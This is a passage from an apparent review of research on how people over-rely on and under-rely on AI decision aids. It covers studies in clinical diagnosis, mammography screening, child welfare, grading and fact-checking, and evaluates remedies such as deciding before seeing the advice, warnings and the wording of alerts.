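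## When do people reject good advice instead?

The clinicians in Campagner's four experiments rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. Researchers have documented this underreliance about as thoroughly as automation bias, and one person can show both during the same task. Reducing people's agreement with an AI can therefore make their decisions worse.

### Algorithm aversion

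*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to ignore an algorithm's recommendations after seeing it make mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey popularised the term in 2015. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews research in which people preferred human judgement despite clear evidence that the algorithm was more accurate, including an experiment on predicting MBA students' performance from their admissions data. Giving people some control over the algorithm's output reduces the aversion, and they will knowingly give up some accuracy to get that control.

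Trusting an aid less after it fails is reasonable, because the failure is evidence about its reliability. People make a mistake when they drop the aid in favour of their own judgement even though that judgement fails more often.

Studies of automation bias have mostly used diagnostic tasks, such as finding a fault in a cockpit, where a person could in principle work out the right answer. Studies of algorithm aversion have mostly used forecasting tasks, such as predicting sales or whether a defendant will miss a court date, which even the best algorithm often gets wrong. Those errors may give people more reasons to lose faith in the algorithm. The division is not strict, though, since the radiologists who gave an AI's predictions about a quarter of the proper weight were making diagnoses.

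### Working less and still not listening

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 1,501 Americans to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each person judged 30 statements and saw an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that each was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates, so about 80% of the statements rated at 80% were true. GPT-4o had no internet access, but participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer.

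Participants classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, and the AI alone would have classified 73.3% correctly. When the AI's estimate was 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, while the AI's answer was no better than a coin toss. But when its estimate was below about 33% or above about 69%, participants would have done better to copy it.

Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was undecided. They checked less, as the attention account of automation bias predicts, yet they rejected too many of the AI's confident predictions. People who spend less time gather less evidence, but they can still give that evidence too much weight if they are overconfident, as these participants were. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29% were true, and the overconfidence was worst among people who had not used any outside source.

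Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky also fitted the answers to a formula like the one for the radiologists. They estimated that participants gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.8 and their own a weight of 1.6, where the ideal is 1 for each. Suppose that half of all statements are true, the AI's evidence favours "true" by 4 to 1, and a participant's own search favours "false" by 3 to 1. If the two are independent, the odds are 4 to 3 that the statement is true, or 57%. With the estimated weights, the participant puts the chance at 34% and answers "false". If she gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.8 but her own a weight of 1, she would put the chance just above 50% and answer "true".

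The researchers estimate that correcting overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while getting people to give the AI enough weight would add only 0.1. The radiologists, by contrast, weighed their own readings about right but gave the AI too little weight. Professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may overrate themselves. This is only a hypothesis, since it rests on two experiments with very different tasks.

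A second group of participants tested several ways of dividing the work.

| Who decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People who saw all the AI's estimates | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, people without its estimates otherwise | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, people with its estimates otherwise | 74.9% |

People therefore contributed most by judging the statements the AI was unsure about, and seeing the AI's estimates for those statements made almost no difference. This division of labour suits trivia better than missile defence, because it removes the human check when the AI is confident, and confident errors may be the most dangerous.

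Even ideal use of an AI leads to some of the errors that experiments count as overreliance. If a calibrated AI gives an answer a 90% probability and its user has no evidence of her own, she should accept the answer, and she will be wrong one time in ten. Rejecting advice can likewise be reasonable even if the advice turns out to be right.

### A faulty score at a child-welfare hotline

Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them software that scored the risk in each case from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child would be removed from home was 18 or more, the software labelled an investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it. The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed wrong data into some of the scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues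 calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions, using 11,802 referrals from before and after the software was introduced.

The workers did use the software. They investigated about 45% of all cases before and after it was introduced, but the rate for cases that deserved the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%. They also noticed many of the scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. When social workers visited these families, they accepted more than half of the underscored cases for services, compared with 15% of the others.

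Scores that were too high misled the workers more often. They investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label, and 57% of those that had it only because of the fault. Some of those families may have needed a visit for reasons the score did not cover, so 57% is not an error rate. But below the top of the scale, the workers treated overestimated scores much like correct ones.

These decisions affected real children, so they are better evidence of how professionals behave than a laboratory exercise. But the workers had unusual advantages. They could look up the correct records behind a faulty score, and they had learned the job without the software. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had neither the time nor the information for such a check. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test which of these advantages mattered, and they ask whether workers hired after the software arrived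 would do as well.

### Advice that fits a prejudice

People can be selective about advice for bad reasons. In *selective adherence*, they follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this by giving people a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. In their first experiment, they found no automation bias. In the second, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. They did not find selective adherence in a later experiment with Dutch civil servants, which took place soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal may have made the officials more careful.

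De-Arteaga and colleagues cite similar evidence from a 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode ratings of low or moderate risk more often for Black defendants than for white ones. By rejecting reassuring advice unevenly, the judges helped to widen the racial gap in incarceration. In Allegheny County, there was no comparable sign that workers' response to the mandatory label put Black children at a disadvantage.

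Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) found in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* that the direction of the advice mattered in another way. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could easily work out the fair mark. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too generous. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

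| Error in the suggested mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too generous | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

After adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%, when the mark was too harsh, but had no significant effect when the mark was too generous. This partly answers the objection to Qazi's trial that bad advice misleads experts whatever its source, because the label added some harm for one kind of error. Most of the harm occurred regardless of the label. A teacher who left the harsh mark unchanged would have been 3 points out, and on average about half of that error remained under either label.

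Goulas and colleagues think teachers left harsh marks unchanged because they saw the AI as competent. This explanation is shaky because, on average, the teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague, and they gave those ratings after choosing their marks. Every suggested mark was wrong, so the experiment also cannot show whether the AI label makes teachers reject correct marks.

### Are people and AI better together?

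*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The paper reports the differences in standard deviations, as Hedges' *g*.

| Comparison | Difference (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
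| Together, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with the AI's help than without it, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The results varied widely between experiments. Compared with the better of the two alone, people working with the AI did worse by 0.27 on tasks with a fixed set of options. On tasks in which they created something, such as a text or an image, they did better by 0.19, but this gain was not statistically significant.

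When the AI is more accurate than the person, doing worse than the AI while using its advice is evidence of underreliance. A person who always followed the AI would be as accurate as the AI. If she is less accurate, she must have introduced more errors than she corrected by overriding its advice. But if she is less accurate than she would be alone, listening to the AI has caused more errors than it prevented.

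Vaccaro and colleagues describe three tasks that other researchers had run with the same design. Departing from the AI's advice lowered overall accuracy in one task and raised it in another. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and the two together were right 69% of the time, 4 percentage points below the AI alone. When people classified pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%, 17 points above the AI alone. People who are good at a task may also be better at telling when the AI is wrong.

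Doctors can lose far more accuracy by rejecting good advice than the participants who judged hotel reviews did. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92%. The physicians had to question the model themselves, so some of the gap between their score and the model's may come from what they asked it.

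The experiments in the meta-analysis used AI from before mid-2023. Current systems outperform people on more tasks, so human overrides probably do net harm in more cases now. However, most of the experiments measured average performance without giving extra weight to rare, severe errors. A person who slightly lowers average performance may still be worth including if they catch such an error.

### The Swedish screening trial

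MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's national screening programme, provides evidence against keeping AI away from radiologists, even though the laboratory experiments on mammography could suggest doing so. The trial assigned 105,934 women either to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes the AI-supported procedure. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

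According to Sánchez, AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers and required 44% fewer readings. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted the *interval cancers* over the next two years. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of a woman's last screening.

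| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met its aim of ruling out an increase of 20% or more. It did not show that AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1, which means no change.

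This result helps check for a loss that a rise in total detections can hide. If the AI had made radiologists much worse at finding the cancers it missed, many of those cancers should have appeared later as interval cancers. A smaller loss is still possible, because gains on other cancers could have offset it. The trial also changed how many radiologists read each mammogram, so its results reflect the whole procedure, not only how much the radiologists deferred to the AI.

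It is also unclear whether finding more cancers with AI helped patients. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, but the rows for screening and interval cancers add up to about 8.0 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.8 without it. Unless chance explains the difference, most of the extra cancers found with AI would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them early may save lives, or it may be *overdiagnosis*, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the patient. As Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

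Other prospective studies also found no loss of detection. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, includes a Korean study in which single radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it. The recall rate did not change significantly. In another trial, replacing one of two radiologists with AI did not reduce detection. According to the review, its pooled estimate should not be used because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

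These findings are compatible with the laboratory results. The AI in Taib's experiment was wrong far more often than in normal practice, whereas MASAI's results cover everyone screened, including the many women for whom the AI was right.

### Judging a remedy by both kinds of error

Suppose a hospital wants its doctors to follow fewer wrong AI recommendations. Of 100 cases in which a doctor's first judgement differs from the AI's, the AI is right in 70 and the doctor in 30. Doctors now switch to the AI's answer 60% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. The table compares two hypothetical remedies.

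| | Switches to right advice | Switches to wrong advice | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At present | 42 of 70 | 18 of 30 | 54 |
| Remedy that makes doctors more sceptical of all advice | 28 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 46 |
| Remedy that helps doctors recognise wrong advice | 42 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 60 |

Both remedies reduce by a third the number of wrong recommendations that doctors follow. If a study measured only this, the remedies would appear equally effective, even though the first makes doctors less accurate overall and the second makes them more accurate.

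In general, for cases where the doctor and the AI disagree and one of them is right,

correct final answers = R × a + W × s

where R is the number of cases in which the AI is right, W is the number in which the doctor is right, a is relative AI reliance and s is relative self-reliance. A remedy that raises s but lowers a improves accuracy only if

W × (rise in s) > R × (fall in a)

In this example, R ÷ W is 70 ÷ 30, so the doctor's accuracy improves only if each percentage point lost in AI reliance brings more than 2.3 points of self-reliance. If she were right in 70 of the cases instead, general scepticism would improve her accuracy. Whether people should agree with an AI less often therefore depends on who is usually right when they disagree. If one kind of mistake is worse than the other, as in cancer screening, the worse mistake must also count for more in the calculation.

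In von Felten's dengue experiment, people using the biased aid followed less bad advice but also rejected far more good advice. A researcher who counted only the bad advice they followed might have wrongly concluded that the biased aid improved their judgement.

A study that tests whether people reject good advice and accept bad advice needs to include both kinds, and a group that receives none. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, a registered trial, gives some teachers no AI suggestion, some a suggested grade, and some a suggested grade with an explanation. The researchers vary the accuracy of some suggestions to see whether teachers accept the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones.

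Experimenters can correct for an unrealistic share of wrong advice by measuring a and s in the experiment and taking R and W from real use. But people may check advice less when it is rarely wrong, so a remedy that works in the laboratory needs to be tested again at the error rate found in real use.

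## Does deciding before seeing the advice help?

One way to make people less dependent on an aid is to have them record their own judgement before they see its advice. Researchers already use this procedure to measure reliance, and some recommend it as a remedy.

Many workplaces show people the advice before they decide. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, software that rates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. An official sees the rating and then confirms or changes it. Officials disagree with the software only 3.2% of the time, although only about 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. As with the bank clerks who never contested SCHUFA's scores, we can't tell from the records whether the officials are deferring to the software, because they never write down a rating of their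 own.

Deciding before seeing the advice could make a person's first judgement independent of it and could also improve their final decision. It can do the first without the second, because the person can still abandon their own judgement after seeing the advice.

Advice can't change an answer that somebody has already recorded, but a person who knows that advice is coming may take less care. In an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues, readers covered less of an image on their first look when CAD marks would follow than when they had no CAD. Advice on earlier cases can also affect later first judgements, as it did for Glickman and Sharot's volunteers, who began to see more faces as sad before the network had given its answer for each one.

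### Making people think first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) brought *cognitive forcing* into research on AI advice. The term comes from medicine and means a procedure that makes people think for themselves when they make a decision. Doctors' versions include checklists, a pause before settling on a diagnosis, and a requirement to explicitly rule out an alternative.

The researchers showed photographs of meals to 199 people recruited online. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI gave them correct advice for 75% of the meals. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

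Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it. The table combines these three forms of cognitive forcing.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
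| Picked the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but they still did much worse than people with no AI when the advice was wrong. Forcing did not significantly improve performance over all the meals combined. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. This drop seems to have offset most of the gain from resisting wrong advice.

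The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly from one another, so the benefit may come from any interruption that gives people time to think, not specifically from committing to an answer.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. An employer who introduces such a procedure should expect some resistance. Forcing helped everyone find the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only people who enjoy demanding thinking became significantly better at the whole task, which also included choosing a replacement.

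Agudo and colleagues found a similar effect in simulated court cases. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements and judged whether three defendants were guilty. A fictitious AI gave them advice, which was wrong for the last defendant. Across two experiments, wrong advice made people less accurate, particularly when they saw it before giving their own judgement.

### Marks that appear afterwards

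In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) tested the timing of CAD marks on mammograms. Her participants were students she had trained to recognise tumours, and one image in ten contained a tumour. As in her team's earlier experiment, a red box marked 60% of the tumours and was misplaced or missing for the rest.

In one experiment, 20 students sometimes saw the box together with the image and sometimes only after giving a first answer. They missed 29% of tumours when they saw the box with the image and 21% when they answered first, with no significant increase in false alarms. This is one of the few results in which deciding first improved overall performance.

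The improvement came from images with a misplaced box. When the box was correct, students missed more tumours if they saw it after deciding (11% instead of 6%), perhaps because they stuck to a first answer of "no tumour". When there was no box, the order made no significant difference, so deciding first did not clearly reduce omission errors in those cases.

Some of the gain may also be an artefact of the scoring, because students only had to say whether a tumour was present, not where it was. A student who had missed the tumour might have changed her answer to "present" because of a misplaced box, and Kunar would have counted the tumour as found. Students spent only about half a second on their second answer, against 1.25 seconds on the first, so they can't have searched the image again very thoroughly. But if misplaced boxes had often changed students' answers, false alarms on healthy images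 should have risen too, and they did not.

Kunar also let students choose whether to see the box after their first answer. They asked for it on only 34% of images, and hardly more often when there was a tumour. They missed 32% of tumours, compared with 26% when the box always came with the image, but false alarms fell from 30% to 17%. People given the choice may skip the advice when they need it, because someone who has overlooked a tumour has no reason to ask for help.

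Kunar notes that the US Food and Drug Administration already requires radiologists to read a mammogram before they turn on CAD. She thinks this should be the default everywhere, and that readers should be trained not to dismiss correct marks that appear later.

### Doctors who judged first

Experts often have established ways of working, so they may respond differently from students. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw an AI's output with the image, and the other eight saw the output only after recording their own diagnoses.

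The radiologists who judged first agreed with the AI on 89% of findings, compared with 91% in the other group. They reported 65% of the findings that the AI had flagged, compared with 71% in the other group. On findings where experts rarely disagree, the radiologists who judged first did better when the AI was wrong (66% correct, compared with 62%) and worse when it was right (94%, compared with 96%). The AI was right far more often than it was wrong, so overall accuracy was about the same, at 90% and 91%.

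The recorded judgements seem to have been independent, but the radiologists then made almost no use of the advice. They changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, which was about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion. They may have anchored on their own first answers instead of the AI's. The procedure did not measurably slow them down.

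In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues used a language model instead of an image classifier. They gave 70 American physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to work as a colleague. One group saw the model's diagnoses before forming their own, and the other answered before seeing the model's view. The model could also compare its reasoning with the physician's and criticise both.

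Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they used the model after answering, and 85% when they saw its output first. The difference between the last two scores was not significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of answering first to 7.6 points in favour of seeing the output first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when they saw the output first.

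This trial gives a reasonable indication of how much deciding first lowers physicians' scores when the advice is good. The model alone averaged 87%, so physicians usually gained by moving towards its answers. Among those who answered first, the score for those important decisions rose in 52 cases after they used the model and fell in 12. The researchers planted no errors in the advice and designed the trial to detect a difference of at least 10 points, so it provides little evidence on whether deciding first protects against bad advice.

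When physicians answered first, their answers also influenced the model. The model was supposed to analyse the case independently, but the physicians had pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, but only 3% of the time when the model had answered first. A physician who treated that agreement as a second opinion would be counting her own judgement twice. The remedy is to let the model finish its analysis before it receives the physician's answer, and to show her the result only after she has answered.

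The largest comparison is *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), from a team led by Orson Xu at Columbia University. The team asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles, and 153 primary care physicians to diagnose a range of skin diseases. Each person judged 12 images twice. Half judged alone and then with an AI, and the other half judged with the AI and then with its advice hidden. Both groups got a second look, so comparing them isolates the effect of order.

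Deciding before seeing the AI's answer made no significant difference to final accuracy among either the public or physicians. But Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, who were right only on images where the AI was right. Seeing the AI first raised the share of deferential participants among the public by 8.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant after adjustment. The largest rise among physicians, 19 points, came when the AI's answer included an explanation written by a language model.

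*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article by Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, overstates this evidence when it concludes that physicians' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first. The 153 physicians were divided among eight conditions, with about 19 in each, so a rise of 19 points represents roughly four people. The measure also doesn't separate deference to the AI from lack of skill. Without the AI, physicians named the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases, and the AI was wrong on only two or three images per person. A physician with that accuracy would get both of two such images wrong 78% of the time even if she ignored the AI completely.

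### An aid that slowly fails

The aid's accuracy stayed roughly constant in all these experiments. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether deciding first would help doctors notice that an aid was breaking down. The 48 participants ranged from final-year medical students (37.5% of the group) to senior physicians. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal.

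The researchers told participants beforehand that the aid had been 96% accurate in validation, but had scripted its answers. It was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half of the participants saw the aid's answer before hearing the recording. The other half listened, gave an answer and rated their confidence, then saw the aid's answer and could change their own.

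Deciding before seeing the advice did not help overall. Average accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where the group that decided first got 52% correct and the other group got 65%. The aid was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so every mistake was an agreement with the aid. The group that decided first ended up agreeing with it on 48% of the sounds, and the other group on 35%.

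These participants could still classify heart sounds on their own. The accuracy of their first, unassisted answers did not change significantly over the four blocks, so tiredness or harder recordings cannot easily explain the decline in assisted accuracy. From the second block onwards, participants were less accurate with the aid than without it, so the aid was doing harm.

Their confidence in those first answers still fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the aid. Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the aid had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the aid had changed, 37.5% said they had noticed a decline, and those who had decided first were no more likely to say so than the other group. Trust ratings fell slightly in both groups, from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, so some participants may have sensed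 a problem they did not report.

### Why the results conflict

In these experiments, deciding first usually left overall accuracy unchanged, but its effect varied when the aid was wrong. It seemed to protect Agudo's participants and, to a small extent, the veterinary radiologists from the aid's errors, while Schlicker's participants did worse.

The accuracy figure that Schlicker's participants received may explain much of this. Suppose a doctor classifies 80% of heart sounds correctly on her own and believes that the aid is right 96% of the time. If their errors are independent, then when they disagree the odds are

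(0.96 × 0.2) ÷ (0.04 × 0.8) = 6

or 6 to 1 that the aid is right. She should switch, unless she has a reason to doubt the 96%. Agudo's participants received no accuracy figure, so they had less reason to give way.

Deciding first may even have made matters worse for Schlicker's participants. A doctor who has just recorded "normal" notices whenever the aid's answer is "abnormal". If she believes the aid is nearly always right, she sees each disagreement as her own mistake. A doctor who sees the aid's answer first may never form a clear opposing view, so she has fewer apparent mistakes to worry about. This would explain the falling confidence. Schlicker and colleagues suggest something similar but call their interpretation exploratory.

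The tasks also differed in how easily people could see that the advice was wrong. A person who has noticed a pile of rice on a plate can see that the AI has overlooked it. A faint murmur is harder to be sure of, and nearly half of Schlicker's participants had no professional experience. An initial judgement probably protects people more when it rests on something they can clearly identify.

Two features of the last block make it hard to interpret. The researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that the system had failed, so they can't separate the effect of the mismatch from that of the wrong answers. The blocks also came in the same order for everyone.

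The difference could also be due to chance, since each group had 24 people and individual scores varied widely. The two groups' patterns across all four blocks differed significantly, but a simple test on the last block alone, using the published averages and standard deviations, gives a p-value of about 0.09. The experiment is good evidence that deciding first does not reliably protect people from a failing aid, but much weaker evidence that it does harm.

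Experience with good advice may also weaken the protection of deciding first. A Norwegian trial, *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026), tests this with 102 people in leadership roles. All participants answer a business question and then see misleading advice, but only half have previously received helpful advice on two other questions. The researcher has finished collecting data but has not posted results.

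### What the record is good for

Even if deciding first does not improve the final decision, the recorded judgements can reveal a failing aid to somebody else. For a question with two possible answers, and independent errors that are equally common for both answers,

disagreement rate = a × (1 − h) + (1 − a) × h

where a is the aid's accuracy and h is the person's. The table applies this to doctors who are right 80% of the time by themselves.

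| Accuracy of the aid | Disagreements per 100 heart sounds |
|---|---|
| 96%, as advertised | 22 |
| 90% | 26 |
| 60% | 44 |
| 50% | 50 |
| 0% | 80 |

A doctor who judges ten sounds would disagree with the aid about twice if it were as accurate as advertised, and about four times if it were right only 60% of the time. She could easily attribute the difference to chance or her own mistakes. If 24 doctors each judged ten sounds, there would be about 54 disagreements out of 240 in the first case and about 106 in the second. That gap is far too large to be chance, and a hospital could spot it without knowing the correct diagnoses.

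A severe failure would also show up in people's final answers, but less clearly, because they have moved towards the aid by then. A rising disagreement rate does not identify the cause, which could be new staff or more difficult patients. It also misses errors that doctors and the aid share.

When a doctor's recorded judgement disagrees with the AI's, a hospital can also refer the case to a second reader. The veterinary radiologists rarely changed their minds and seldom wanted a second opinion, so an automatic referral would be better than leaving the choice to the first reader. The second reader should judge the case before seeing the first reader's answer or the AI's, as in independent double reading. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that regular unaided judgements might also preserve doctors' skills, although their experiment was too short to test this.

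Deciding first can help only if people do it, and the officers of the *Royal Majesty* never made a first judgement. If the ship's rules had required them to plot the second receiver's position every hour before looking at the GPS, the master could have seen the growing gap between the two positions on the chart without relying on his officers' reports.

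## Do warnings, explanations and training help?

Warnings, explanations and training require less effort from people than having to decide before they see the advice. Ideally, these measures would help people reject wrong advice without also making them reject correct advice, but few experiments have measured both effects properly.

### Warnings that the aid can be wrong

A warning should make people who overrate an aid trust it less, so that they check its advice more often or demand more evidence before agreeing. But a general warning doesn't identify which advice is wrong, so it could also make people doubt good advice.

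*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) tested a mild and a strong warning on people without medical training who searched mammograms for tumours. As in Kunar's other experiments, red boxes surrounded 60% of the tumours and were misplaced or missing for the rest. In the first experiment, 20 people read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers, and another 20 read that the boxes were likely to make them miss a cancer if used incorrectly. The two groups did not differ significantly in missed tumours or false alarms.

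The second experiment used a much blunter message. It told 20 new participants that the boxes were often incorrect and that they should ignore them, while 20 others read that the boxes were accurate and that they should use them. The warned group missed fewer tumours when the box was misplaced, and raised fewer false alarms on healthy images that had a box. Both differences were only just statistically significant. The two groups found about the same number of correctly marked tumours, even though one had been told to ignore the boxes. Kunar and Watson think a bright red box draws the eye whether or not the viewer wants to look at it. If so, the warning mainly affected what people did after they looked.

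The third experiment repeated the strong warning with tumours in only 10% of images. The warning again reduced false alarms on images with a misleading box, but no longer significantly reduced misses. In both experiments, it did not significantly help people find tumours in images with no box.

Every participant received either a warning or encouragement, so the experiments can't show whether the warning made people more careful or the encouragement made the others less careful. The strong message also ordered participants to ignore the aid as well as warning them about it, an order a hospital could hardly give about software it had just bought.

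Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, reused the invented disease from their earlier work. A simulated AI labelled 50 of 60 tissue samples correctly but always mislabelled the ten that had one mix of cells. Participants later classified more samples without the AI. The table gives their error rates on the mix it had mislabelled.

| Experiment | Message about AI | Errors with the AI | Errors alone afterwards |
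|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No accuracy figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning about errors and bias | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning about errors and bias | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any stage | 4% (no AI) | 6% |

Vicente and Matute recommend stating an AI's error rate ("20% wrong") rather than the equivalent accuracy rate ("80% correct"), because only the group told the error rate did significantly better than the group given no figure. That difference appeared only in the second half of the AI phase. The two wordings did not differ significantly from each other, so the advantage of stating the error rate is uncertain.

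The general warning clearly reduced errors in the second experiment, with 198 people, but made almost no difference in the third while the AI was switched on. Once the AI was gone, the warned and unwarned groups' error rates did not differ significantly. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected people after the AI was removed, because only the unwarned group made significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI, but comparing the warned and unwarned groups directly is more relevant. Warned groups made fewer errors in every row of the table, so warnings probably help somewhat, but in the third experiment people with the AI still made about eight times as many errors as people without it.

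The warnings did not make people worse at classifying samples that the AI labelled correctly. However, people could classify most of those samples almost perfectly by themselves, so rejecting good advice would barely have lowered their accuracy. A warning might reduce accuracy more in a task where people need the aid.

Knowing an aid's error rate is also not enough to catch its errors. In the first experiment, people who were not told the AI's error rate estimated it at 22% on average. This was closer to the true 17% than the estimates of either group that was told a figure, yet they followed the AI's wrong advice most often. The AI made all its mistakes on one kind of sample, which people could not identify from an average error rate.

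### The wording of an alert

A designer can also express doubt in the alert itself. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced the red box with a written message beside the mammogram. Their 152 participants, again not medical readers, each searched 300 images, 30 of which contained a cancer. The simulated aid flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images. An alert had a likelihood ratio of 2 and raised the chance of cancer from 10% to 18%.

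The alert read "Cancer Present" for some participants and "Cancer Likely" for others. Images without an alert had no message for some participants and were labelled "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" for others.

Patterson and Kunar's participants missed the fewest cancers overall when the aid displayed "Cancer Present" on flagged images and nothing on the rest. The researchers had expected that hedged wording might instead make people search more thoroughly, as the strong warning had. False alarms did not differ significantly between the four designs. The definite wording also widened the gap between misses on flagged and unflagged cancers, so people seem to have depended more on the aid even though they missed fewer cancers in total.

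Participants also missed more cancers when the aid printed "Cancer Absent" on every unflagged image than when it left those images blank, although the message added no information. A reader who takes "absent" literally has little reason to keep searching, but 10 of the 190 unflagged images in this experiment contained a cancer. That is about 5%, or half the base rate.

The comparison spans four separate experiments with fewer than 40 people each. Participants missed more flagged cancers than unflagged ones when "Cancer Likely" appeared only on flagged images, which is hard to explain. Patterson and Kunar recommend that researchers test the best-performing design in clinics, but its message that a cancer was present was false in 82% of alerts. Leaving unflagged images blank is easier to recommend because it does not require overstating the evidence for cancer.

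### Why explanations can increase agreement with wrong advice

An explanation should let a person judge a particular recommendation instead of the aid in general. If a loan officer sees that the software rejected an applicant because of a debt she has already repaid, he can correct the mistake.

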